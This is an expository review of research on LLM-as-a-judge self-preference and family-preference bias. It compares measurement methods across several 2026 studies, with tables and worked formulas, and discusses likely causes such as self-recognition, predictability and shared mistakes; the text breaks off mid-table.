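Random voting is easy to detect if the same judge also votes on answers that it didn't write. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the judge's answer had lost to a reference model's answer. They then found other models that had lost to the same reference answer on the same question, and had the judge compare those losing answers with it. A judge's self-preference is then

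(how often it picks its own losing answer) − (how often it picks other models' losing answers).

If the judge is merely confused by a hard question, both rates will be high and the difference will be close to zero.

The team repeated four earlier studies in this way, including both of those above, with 16 models and nine datasets. For AlpacaEval, they used the answers and verdicts released by Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues. The table shows the verdicts of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes when the reference answer came from Llama 3.1 70B. The middle column can be calculated from the other two.

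| Judge | Picked its own losing answer | Picked other models' losing answers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was indeed choosing at random. Larger judges looked less biased before because they voted for their own losing answers less often. But they voted for other models' losing answers even less often, so the gap between the two rates grows with judge size, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

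Across all the experiments, Roytburg and colleagues report that only 51% of earlier "examples" of self-preference, each a combination of a judge and a dataset, remain statistically significant. In the paper's main table, 28 of 54 combinations pass the usual 5% threshold. About three would pass by chance if no judge favoured itself.

The other headline figure in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 89.6%, has been described in several ways. The abstract's wording suggests that the significant results cover 89.6% of all self-preference. The plain-language summary on the conference's page describes the figure as the share of reported instances without genuine self-preference. The meaning that fits the data is in the introduction and conclusion, where the judge's votes on other models' failures account, on average, for 89.6% of the previously measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. Averaging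 the reductions in the table gives the same number if the two news-summary datasets are left out.

The remaining 10.4% is not negligible. The original measure counts every vote for one's own losing answer as self-preference, so a judge choosing at random would score 50%. In those same 50 combinations, judges picked their own losing answers about 39% of the time on average, and about five percentage points of that remain after the comparison. The average in the 28 significant combinations is about ten points, though selecting only significant results inflates it. One of the largest effects, 20 points, is for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH-500, the judge with the 86% harmful rate, but it is based on only 20 questions because the model seldom gets one wrong.

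The comparison also makes the evidence for one possible remedy less clear. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues found that judges backed their own mistakes less often when they wrote out their reasoning before voting, but Roytburg and colleagues call the benefit inconsistent. In their tables, reasoning lowered the difference in 11 of 15 combinations and raised it in four. The largest rise was from −2.8 to 18.4 points, for Qwen2.5 14B on maths. The two runs covered different sets of failed questions, so some of these changes may not be due to the reasoning.

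The method's main weakness is that two losing answers may not be equally bad. GPT-4 picked its own losing summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles 49% of the time and other models' losing summaries 67% of the time. The other models were Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4, so their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

For the strongest judges, the comparison may instead overstate self-preference. If the other losing answers come from weaker models, they may be plainly worse than the judge's own, and the judge would be right to reject them more often. That could explain part of the increase in measured bias with model size in the Qwen table. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this on the maths, exam and coding questions by using only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. Qwen2.5 72B's average difference fell from 12.8 points to 7.9.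 Qwen2.5 32B's fell from 11.6 to 3.9, with a standard error of 3.9, so it may not favour itself at all on these questions. The team regards these checks as consistent with its main results, but the drops for the largest Qwen models suggest that answer quality still accounts for some of their apparent bias.

### The same answers under different judges

Researchers don't need to match answers for quality if different judges mark the same answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to study family preference, the tendency of a judge to favour other models from its own series. No judge in the study marks its own answers.

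The team used four families of open models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, each with a larger and a smaller model. Models from all four families answered 194 open-ended prompts from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and WildBench. A judge from each family then compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, which makes 194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges = 9,312 judgments. An answer that won in both orders got one point. If the verdict changed with the order, each answer got half a point.

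Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average number of points that judge *j* gives to candidate family *c*. It has four parts:

*P*(*j*, *c*) = *m* + *a*(*j*) + *b*(*c*) + *g*(*j*, *c*)

Here *m* is the overall average, *a*(*j*) is the judge's general generosity, *b*(*c*) is the strength of the candidate family, and *g*(*j*, *c*) is whatever this judge adds for this family, which includes any favouritism. By definition, the *b* terms sum to zero over the four families, and the *g* terms sum to zero across candidates for each judge and across judges for each candidate. Each comparison is worth exactly one point in total, so every judge gives 0.5 on average, which makes *m* = 0.5 and *a*(*j*) = 0.

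The obvious way to measure favouritism is to ask whether a judge gives its own family *f* more than it gives the other three. If the table of points has a row for each judge and a column for each candidate, this compares cells along a row. The judge's own family gets 0.5 + *b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*). Because the terms sum to zero, the other three average 0.5 − [*b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)]/3. The difference is

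row-wise = (4/3) × [*b*(*f*) + *g*(*f*, *f*)],

which includes *b*(*f*), the family's strength. A judge from a strong family will therefore look biased even if it is fair.

The alternative is to compare what family *f* gets from its own judge with what it gets from the other three, down a column. All four cells contain the same *b*(*f*), so it cancels:

column-wise = (4/3) × *g*(*f*, *f*).

Qwen was the strongest of the four families and Yi the weakest. The published figures give:

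| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Points from its own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| Average that this judge gave the other families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Row-wise difference | 0.160 | −0.004 |
| Average from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Column-wise difference | 0.076 | 0.076 |

Qwen's and Yi's judges each gave their own family 7.6 points out of 100 (0.076) more than the other judges did, but the row-wise measure makes Qwen's judge look heavily biased and Yi's look fair. The four judges together gave Qwen an average of 0.563, so its strength *b* is 0.063. Four thirds of that is 0.084, exactly the amount by which Qwen's row-wise figure exceeds 0.076. For Yi, *b* is −0.060, which lowers the row-wise figure by 0.080 and hides the favouritism almost completely.

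The column-wise difference is positive for all four families: 8.4 points for Gemma, 7.6 each for Yi and Qwen, and 3.4 for Llama. The average is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4. Awuni and colleagues tried 72 variations of the analysis. The average stayed positive in all of them but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points, so the direction of the difference is much more certain than its size. Without the Qwen judge, the average falls to 3.7 points.

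Even the column-wise figure slightly overstates how much a judge favours its own family, because the other three judges favour theirs too and so give fewer points to everyone else. This explains the factor of four thirds. On average, a judge gave its own family 0.551, about 0.05 more than the 0.5 a neutral judge would give an average family.

### Do people agree with the family's own judge?

Awuni and colleagues had three researchers label 400 pairs without knowing which models had written the answers. They dropped one annotator under rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, with a kappa of 0.482, and 248 of these had verdicts from all four judges. On this set, the same-family effect was 0.370 without the human labels in the statistical model and 0.382 with them. (These are log-odds, and 0.370 means that belonging to the judge's family raises an answer's odds of winning by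 about 45%.)

The team takes this as evidence that differences in quality don't explain the effect. However, the design almost guarantees the result, because all four judges read every pair. An answer has the same quality whether its own family's judge or another judge marks it, so a control for quality has almost nothing to correct.

A more useful test would be to check which verdict people agree with on the pairs where the family's own judge disagrees with the other three. If people usually agree with the family's own judge, that judge may be picking up merits that the others miss. The study doesn't report this, so it shows that judges prefer their own family's answers more than other judges do, but not that this extra preference is mistaken.

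Familiar wording may explain part of the effect. On average, judges gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference in predictability to the statistical model, the same-family effect fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the favouritism, because something else could make the text both more predictable and more highly rated.

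### Order effects and the choice of panel

These judges were also very sensitive to order. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs, far more than the 10% to 17% that Norman and colleagues found in newer judges. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen.

If a judge picks a different winner more than 50% of the time when the answers swap places, random errors alone can't explain it. A judge that prefers one answer and picks it with probability *p* each time gives different verdicts with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is at most one half. A judge that ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q* gives different verdicts with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which can be much higher. Gemma's rate matches a *q* of about 0.88.

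Splitting the point when the swap changes the verdict keeps this habit from being counted as favouritism, but it also removes any real favouritism in those pairs. On the pairs with a consistent verdict, the family effect is 21.1 points instead of 6.7. This isn't a corrected estimate, because Qwen contributes far more of these pairs than Gemma does, and they are more likely to include preferences strong enough to survive the swap.

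A *panel* combines the verdicts of several judges. A panel in which one judge shares a family with one of the candidates picked a different winner from a balanced panel of all four families in 18.5% of comparisons. Leaving one family out of the balanced panel changed the winner in between 2.2% and 13.4% of comparisons. Using only Gemma changed it in 58.3%, largely because Gemma so often picks whichever answer comes first. These figures combine favouritism with order effects and ordinary disagreement, so the 18.5% measures how much the choice of judges matters, and only part of it is due to family preference.

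Awuni and colleagues also compare their 6.7 points with the win rates of the top ten models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the typical gap between adjacent models is 1.09 points. The two quantities aren't the same, but an effect of this size could plausibly reorder models this close together.

### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | How often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a right one | Whether it would do the same for another model's wrong answer; anything about open-ended tasks |
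| Gold judgment | Whether a judge rates itself higher than other models rate it | Whether the judge is biased or just inaccurate; whether the other models are right |
| Other models' failures | Whether a judge backs its own failures more than other models' | Whether the failures were equally bad |
| Same answers, different judges | Whether a family does better under its own judge | Which judge is right; any preference that all the judges share |

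An evaluator could apply the last method to Bloom by rescoring its transcripts with outside judges. Bloom's judge marks each transcript separately, so its general leniency, *a*(*j*), is no longer zero, and the evaluator has to subtract it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lower scores mean better behaviour and that two sets of judges mark the same transcripts:

| Transcripts from | Claude as judge | Outside judges | Difference |
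|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| Other models | 5.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

Claude's judge is half a point more lenient towards all models, and a further half point more lenient towards Claude models. Only the extra leniency towards Claude models could be favouritism, but it could also arise because Claude's judge assesses Claude's behaviour more accurately than the outside judges do. The evaluator should therefore use any human labelling on the Claude transcripts where the judges disagree most.

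## How strongly do current models favour their own answers?

Estimates from 2026 range from no measurable preference to a preference strong enough to move a model's answers from the middle of the ranking to near the top. One large test, from September 2026, uses the fixed-answer comparison that Awuni and colleagues applied to four families of older open models, except that each judge also marks its own answers.

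### Eight models rank each other's medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study, tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight models answered 620 questions that practising US doctors had submitted through OpenEvidence, a medical platform, and then all eight judged the answers. Each judge saw the eight answers to a question together, in random order and without the models' names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked all eight without ties. The ranking didn't have to follow the scores. The study collected 13,760 judgments, including those from the further experiments described below.

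The main measure is Answer Rank Bias:

(average rank from the seven other judges) − (rank from the judge that wrote the answer)

Suppose a model ranks its own answer 2nd, and the other judges rank it 3rd, 3rd, 4th, 4th, 4th, 5th and 5th. Their average is 4, so the bias is 4 − 2 = +2 places. The bias can also be positive when a model ranks its own answer low. If it ranks its answer 6th and the others rank it 7th on average, the bias is +1.

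All eight judges had a positive bias, averaging +1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). The table's two columns of average ranks come from the published win rates and overall ranks, so they match the bias only to within rounding.

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias | Score bias | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
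| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.6 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers close to the top of the field, while the other judges ranked them slightly below the middle. Using Sol as the only judge would have badly distorted the ranking. This matters for medical AI benchmarks, where OpenAI's models are the most common judges, according to a 2026 review that Ansari and colleagues cite.

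The bias depended far more on the judge than on the subject. Among the medical specialties, the average bias ranged only from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why the three measures disagree

The last two columns of the table measure self-preference in other ways. *Win rate* is the share of rival answers that a judge ranks below its own. *Score bias* is the score a judge gives its own answer minus the average score the other judges give it, on the 0–5 scale. Sol shows the strongest self-preference by rank, Gemini 3.7 Flash by score bias and Claude Opus 5 by win rate.

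Compared with the other judges, Terra favoured its own answers much more than Opus did. Terra placed its answers above 93.7% of rivals, while the other judges placed them above only about 62%, a gap of about 32 percentage points. Opus placed its own answers above 99.4% of rivals, but the other judges also ranked them best, above about 86%, so the gap was only about 13 points.

Score bias gives the opposite impression of Terra, which scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. But a low score can also reflect how strict a judge is in general. If Terra scored every rival's answers 1.5 points lower than the other judges did (an invented figure), it would still rank itself too high despite its negative score bias. Ranks avoid this problem because every judge, strict or lenient, assigns the same eight places.

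The other judges ranked Opus's answers 2.0 on average, so its rank bias could not have exceeded about one place even if it had always put itself first. Its actual rank bias, +0.97, was almost at that limit. Because Opus had less room than Sol to rank itself higher, the table doesn't show that it favours itself less. Opus's score bias was also limited, since its answers averaged 23.1 points out of 25.

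### Without a rubric, with names, and in longer conversations

One possible cause of the bias was the rubric, which might reward a style of answer that some models both write and favour as judges. Ansari and colleagues had the judges re-rank the answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. The average bias was +1.26, practically the same as before, and Qwen 3.8 27B's bias was the only one no longer clearly above zero. The two sets of rankings agreed on 91.5% of pairs, so the rubric had little influence on which answers the judges preferred.

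On 200 questions, the team also told the judges which model had written each answer, and the average bias fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15. Hiding the names therefore does not reduce self-preference on this material.

The preference extended to related models. Judges ranked the two answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues say they can't separate a judge's preference for its own answer from its preference for its sibling's, because this figure combines the two. But the published averages are enough for a rough estimate. Let *w* be the number of places by which a model ranks its own answer above where the other families' judges put it, and *s* the same figure for its sibling judging that answer. The family result is the average of the two, and Answer Rank Bias counts the sibling as one of the seven other judges, so

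(*w* + *s*)/2 = 1.27 and *w* − *s*/7 = 1.22.

This gives a *w* of about 1.4 and an *s* of about 1.2. If both published averages weight all the answers equally, the models favoured answers from the same developer's other models almost as much as their own. Replacing a judge with one of those other models would then remove little of the bias.

The effect was about half as large in simulated consultations. Each of the eight models played the doctor in 200 cases adapted from clinical teaching material, while a Mistral model played the patient. The judges ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62 places, with no clear trend as the conversations got longer. The bias was positive for all 32 combinations of model and length, though it was not statistically significant for three of them.

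A model's win rate for itself is a poor measure of its bias, as the results for Qwen 3.5 122B show. Its consultations ranked first of the eight after two turns and last after eight turns. Its win rate for itself fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, but its rank bias fell only from +0.62 to +0.41.

Length also affected the rankings. For the doctors' questions, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, although Norman and colleagues had found almost no link between length and verdict in their pairwise tests. An answer's length is the same for every judge, so a shared preference for long answers can't produce rank bias, but a judge that favours them more than the other judges do still could.

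### Who is right when a judge disagrees with its peers?

Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study appeared, so it is unclear whether Sol overrates its own answers or the other seven judges underrate them. For instance, Sol's answers might reflect a recent change in treatment that the other judges don't account for.

The eight judges can't all be right, however. Whatever the correct ranking is, the eight answers to a question must have an average rank of 4.5. As a group, the judges gave their own answers an average rank of about 3.4, which is about 1.1 places too high. A physicians' review could show which models overrate their own answers, but it couldn't show that none of them do.

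The error may still come from gaps in knowledge rather than favouritism, as with the judge that wrongly treats a clock's hands as overlapping 24 times a day. The study also used only one answer per model and question and ran each judging condition once, so it can't show how much its figures would vary across repeats.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, does have human labels for the answers. It takes a judge's excess preference for a related model over the human labels, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. With Claude Sonnet 4 judging Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the result is +7.6 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 10.1). But if *J*, *C* and *H* are the preferences of the judge, the controls and the humans on the same comparisons, then

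(*J* − *H*) − (*C* − *H*) = *J* − *C*.

The human labels cancel out, so the figure shows that Sonnet 4 favoured its relative's answers more than the control judges did, but not whether Sonnet 4 or the control judges were closer to the human labels.

### Yes-or-no criteria

Marking against a rubric might leave less room for favouritism, because the judge only decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using 12 judges and three benchmarks. A program can check every verdict on two of the benchmarks, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". For LiveCodeBench, the team used 177 coding problems with 5,685 tests, and the judge had to decide whether code would pass each test. The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical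 conversations and over 48,000 criteria, many of them subjective, and the team used the majority vote of five models as the correct verdict.

The measure looks only at criteria that an answer failed, and asks how often the judge wrongly passed it:

(share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. A judge that is lenient to every model also gets 1, because leniency raises both shares. The table gives the ratios for six of the judges, with 95% intervals.

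| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
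| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |

GPT-5 was the most accurate of the 12 judges on LiveCodeBench, giving the right verdict 97% of the time, even though its ratio was 20. The ratio is the rate at which it passed its own faulty code divided by the rate at which it passed other models' faulty code. A judge this accurate rarely passes other models' faulty code, so it is dividing by a very small number. If it passed 1% of their failures and 20% of its own, the ratio would be 20.

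GPT-5's own failures are also harder for it to detect, because it would probably have written different code if it had identified why its code would fail a test. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference remains after controlling for difficulty and the quality of the judge, but the ratio itself is not adjusted for difficulty. The interval is probably also too narrow, because the team resampled the test results as if they were independent. One faulty program can fail dozens of tests, so a handful of programs may account for much of the result.

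The practical effect is clearer on HealthBench, where GPT-5 overestimated its own score by about 4 points compared with the group of judges. The largest distortion for any model was about 10 points, enough to reorder leading models. But four of the 12 judges were significantly less likely to overlook their own failures than those of unrelated models, and Llama 4 Maverick was 29% less likely. Pombal and colleagues note that using a vote among models as the standard makes the bias look smaller, because the voters include models from the judges' own families.

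### Image captions

Models that read images show a similar preference. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 such models caption 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored every caption, both with and without human-written captions for comparison, producing 1.3 million scores.

The team first put the judges on a common scale to remove differences in strictness. Then, for each model's captions, it calculated how many standard deviations the model's own score was above the average from all 12 judges. It calls this the philautia score, from the Greek for self-love. All 12 models had positive scores in both settings. With human captions available, the scores ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B, and GPT-4o scored 0.55.

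In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's caption described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the picture. Most of the other judges rightly scored the caption below their usual level, but Gemini gave it full marks.

The philautia score measures how unusual a judge's opinion of itself is, not how much that opinion changes the marks. With 12 judges it can't exceed √11, or about 3.3, so InternVL's 3.02 means that nearly all the disagreement about its captions came from its own high scores. If the other 11 judges agreed closely, a very small gap in marks could produce a score that high. One outlying judge can also lower the score. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions unusually low, and excluding LLaVA-1.5 raises Qwen2.5-VL's philautia score from 0.49 to 0.93. The scores are therefore good evidence that self-preference was common among these models, but they don't reliably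 show which model favoured itself most.

### Studies that found no preference, or the reverse

Several benchmark teams have checked their own judges for self-preference and found little or none.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), which tests how models handle risks to children, used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 as judges and found no strong pattern of judges favouring models from their own family. The check mattered because Opus carries 70% of the weight in the combined score and two Claude models had the lowest failure rates. The combined verdicts agreed with parents' at a kappa of 0.55, about as well as two parents agreed with each other, which makes a large bias less likely.

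In *JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 scored how harmful fake news articles were, including articles they had written themselves. There was no significant difference between a model's scores for its own articles and for the others'. However, it's unclear how self-preference would affect these scores. A judge that favoured its own writing might rate it as more convincing, which would raise the harm score, or as more responsible, which would lower it, and the two effects could cancel out.

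A test of AI agents' tool use gives firmer evidence, because a program supplies the correct marks. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 overrated its own output by 0.012 on average, on a scale where 1 is full accuracy. Its average errors for four other models ranged from −0.024 to +0.034, so it showed no overall preference for its own output. On individual measures, its errors in marking its own output ranged from −0.077 to +0.172, and the paper doesn't rule out a preference on one of them, whether the agent made its calls in the right sequence.

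*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) used the same kind of comparison as the Stanford study, with four models that each wrote and judged summaries. Judges gave their own summaries win rates within 1.5 points of those the other three judges gave them. Unrelated models disagreed far more, with GPT-4o mini rating Qwen3-235B's summaries 13 to 16 points above the consensus and GPT-OSS-120B rating them 10 to 15 points below it. With only one judge, either gap could easily have been mistaken for favouritism or hostility.

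Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether judges favoured answers from their own model family in a benchmark of health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Compared with the other judges, Sarvam-M rated its own family's answers 0.028 standard deviations higher, while Llama and Qwen3 rated theirs 0.008 and 0.035 lower. None of these differences is distinguishable from zero.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) used large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to compare pieces of writing advice, some of them written by smaller models from the same families. Compared with the other two judges, the Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher and the Llama judge gave its own 2.6 points higher, but the Qwen judge gave its own 2.8 points lower. The judges differed at least as much over families other than their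 own. For example, the Gemma judge rated Llama's advice 5.1 points lower than the other judges did. The study gives no intervals, so Qwen's negative value may be due to chance.

### Why the results differ so much

The table puts some of these results on a common scale by showing how much higher a win rate judges gave their own or their family's answers than the other judges did. Where judges ranked eight answers, moving up one place means beating one more of the seven rivals, which adds 14.3 percentage points to the win rate.

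| What the judges marked | Whose answers | Difference in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' questions | Their own | 17.4 on average (4.6 to 42.0) |
| Simulated consultations | Their own | 7.6 to 8.9, depending on length |
| Summaries | Their own | Within 1.5 |
| Open-ended prompts (four-family panel) | Their family's | 6.7 on average (3.4 to 8.4) |
| Advice on stories | Their family's | 1.2 on average (−2.8 to 3.8) |

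A judge that looks fair on one task may be biased on another. The same eight models showed half as much bias in consultations as on single questions, and GPT-5's ratio was 20 on code but about 1.5 on medical conversations. The studies in the last two rows both used Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models and compared each family's judge with the others. Qwen's judge favoured its family by 7.6 points on open-ended prompts but marked it down by 2.8 points on writing advice.

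A model's developer does not reliably predict how strongly it favours its own answers. OpenAI's models had the largest bias in the Stanford study and on LiveCodeBench, but GPT-5.4 showed no overall preference when judging tool use, and GPT-4o was among the least biased judges of captions.

The same preference can look larger or smaller depending on the marking format. The Stanford judges had to put eight answers in strict order. If several answers are nearly equal, a slight preference for one can move it up two or three places, which may be why the average bias looks large in ranks but is only 0.17 points on the 0–5 scale. Stahl and colleagues counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer in both orders. They recorded a tie otherwise, which pulls every win rate towards 50% and makes any bias look smaller. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found self-preference significantly worse when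 open models compared two answers than when they marked each answer against a rubric or gave it an overall score.

With few judges, it is hard to tell whose scores are unusual. With three, the result for Qwen depends on only two other judges, and if both happen to like Qwen's style, its own judge will look harsh. With two, there is no way to tell which judge is unusual. *GAUGE* (2026), a study of agents that carry out tasks for users, compared the scores given by two judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The gap between their scores was 0.75 points wider, on a seven-point scale, for Claude agents than for other agents. *GAUGE* attributes this to Opus favouring its own family, but the same figure would result if GPT-5.5 marked Claude agents down.

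Some of the null results are also too imprecise to rule out a modest bias. In the summaries study, no difference was close to significant (p of at least 0.43). For a difference of 1.5 points, a p-value that high implies a standard error of nearly two points or more, so the study could easily have missed a preference like the 3.4 points that Awuni and colleagues found for Llama. The family check by Mukherjee and colleagues could also have missed a preference of a tenth of a standard deviation. The Stanford study, by contrast, measured its average to within 0.04 places, or about half a point of win rate.

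How much this bias matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In *GAUGE*, the extra 0.75 points for Claude agents barely changed the agents' ranking (the rank correlation between the two judges was 0.92), evidently because their scores were far enough apart. But the same 0.75 points could decide whether an agent passes a fixed threshold, or which of two closely matched agents comes first.

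## Why do judges favour their own family, and what reduces it?

A judge might favour an answer because it recognises its own writing, finds the text predictable, makes the same mistakes as the writer, was used to train the writer, or sees its own name on the answer. Each cause needs a different remedy. Hiding the writers' names, for example, doesn't correct mistakes that the judge and the writer share.

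### Recognising one's own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of news summaries. The models had to pick the better summary in one task and the one they had written in another. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The team then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, and after 500 examples both were right more than 90% of the time. Across the trained versions, self-preference rose linearly with recognition, and versions trained on unrelated tasks, such as comparing length, fitted the same line. But a model trained to pick its own summary from a pair may keep picking it when asked which summary is better. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation alone doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference.

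*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) found a similar link between self-recognition and self-preference without training the judges. The models answered multiple-choice questions about long stories and articles, gave a reason for each answer, and then judged pairs in which only one answer was right. DeepSeek V3 chose its own answer 73% of the time, although that answer was right only 66% of the time. When a judge's own answer was wrong, its tendency to recognise the answer as its own had a correlation of 0.63 with its tendency to prefer it.

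### Text that the judge finds predictable

A judge could also favour its own text without recognising it, simply by favouring any text that it would have been likely to write. *Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gives the *i*-th token a probability of *pᵢ*, given the tokens before it, then over *N* tokens

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*).

Lower perplexity means more predictable text. For example, perplexity is 4 if every token has a probability of one quarter, and 2 if each has a probability of one half.

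Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model judges with people's votes on Chatbot Arena. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. Four of the six open models they could test favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most of the judges chose their own answers about as often as other models' answers, so authorship itself seemed to add little.

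GPT-4 showed the strongest self-preference in the study. It agreed with people on 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer, but on only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other answer. The team couldn't obtain GPT-4's perplexities, so predictability is only a possible explanation for its bias. The six open models were weak ones from 2023. Newer Llama models also favoured predictable text, but the data contained none of their own answers.

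A preference for predictable text would explain why judges favour models from their own family as well as themselves, since models with similar training tend to write similar text. Awuni and colleagues found that accounting for predictability reduced the same-family effect by 61%, which fits this explanation.

### Shared mistakes

Two models can also make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures this with a variant of Cohen's kappa. This metric compares two models' answers to multiple-choice questions and corrects for the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce.

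Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of ten-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of the questions and both would choose the same wrong option on about 0.4%, so they would agree 64.4% of the time. If they actually agree 74% of the time, their similarity is (0.74 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or 0.27. (The published measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, rather than just its final choice.)

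Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without reference answers. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher marks were deserved, because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. But after the team controlled for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, with 51% against 41%.

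This bias doesn't require a family connection, so a judge from another developer can show it too.

### Training on a relative's output

Many smaller models learn from answers written by a larger one. If the larger model later acts as the judge, it may favour its student's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Preference Leakage* (2025). They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three teacher models then judged the students against each other.

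Let *W*(*i*, *j*) be the win rate that teacher *j* gives to the student of teacher *i*, and *Aᵢ* the average of the win rates that this student gets from the two teachers. The leakage score is

½ × {[*W*(*i*, *i*) − *Aᵢ*]/*Aᵢ* + [*W*(*j*, *j*) − *Aⱼ*]/*Aⱼ*}.

If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%. These are the averages over two benchmarks of open-ended prompts:

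| Teachers | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
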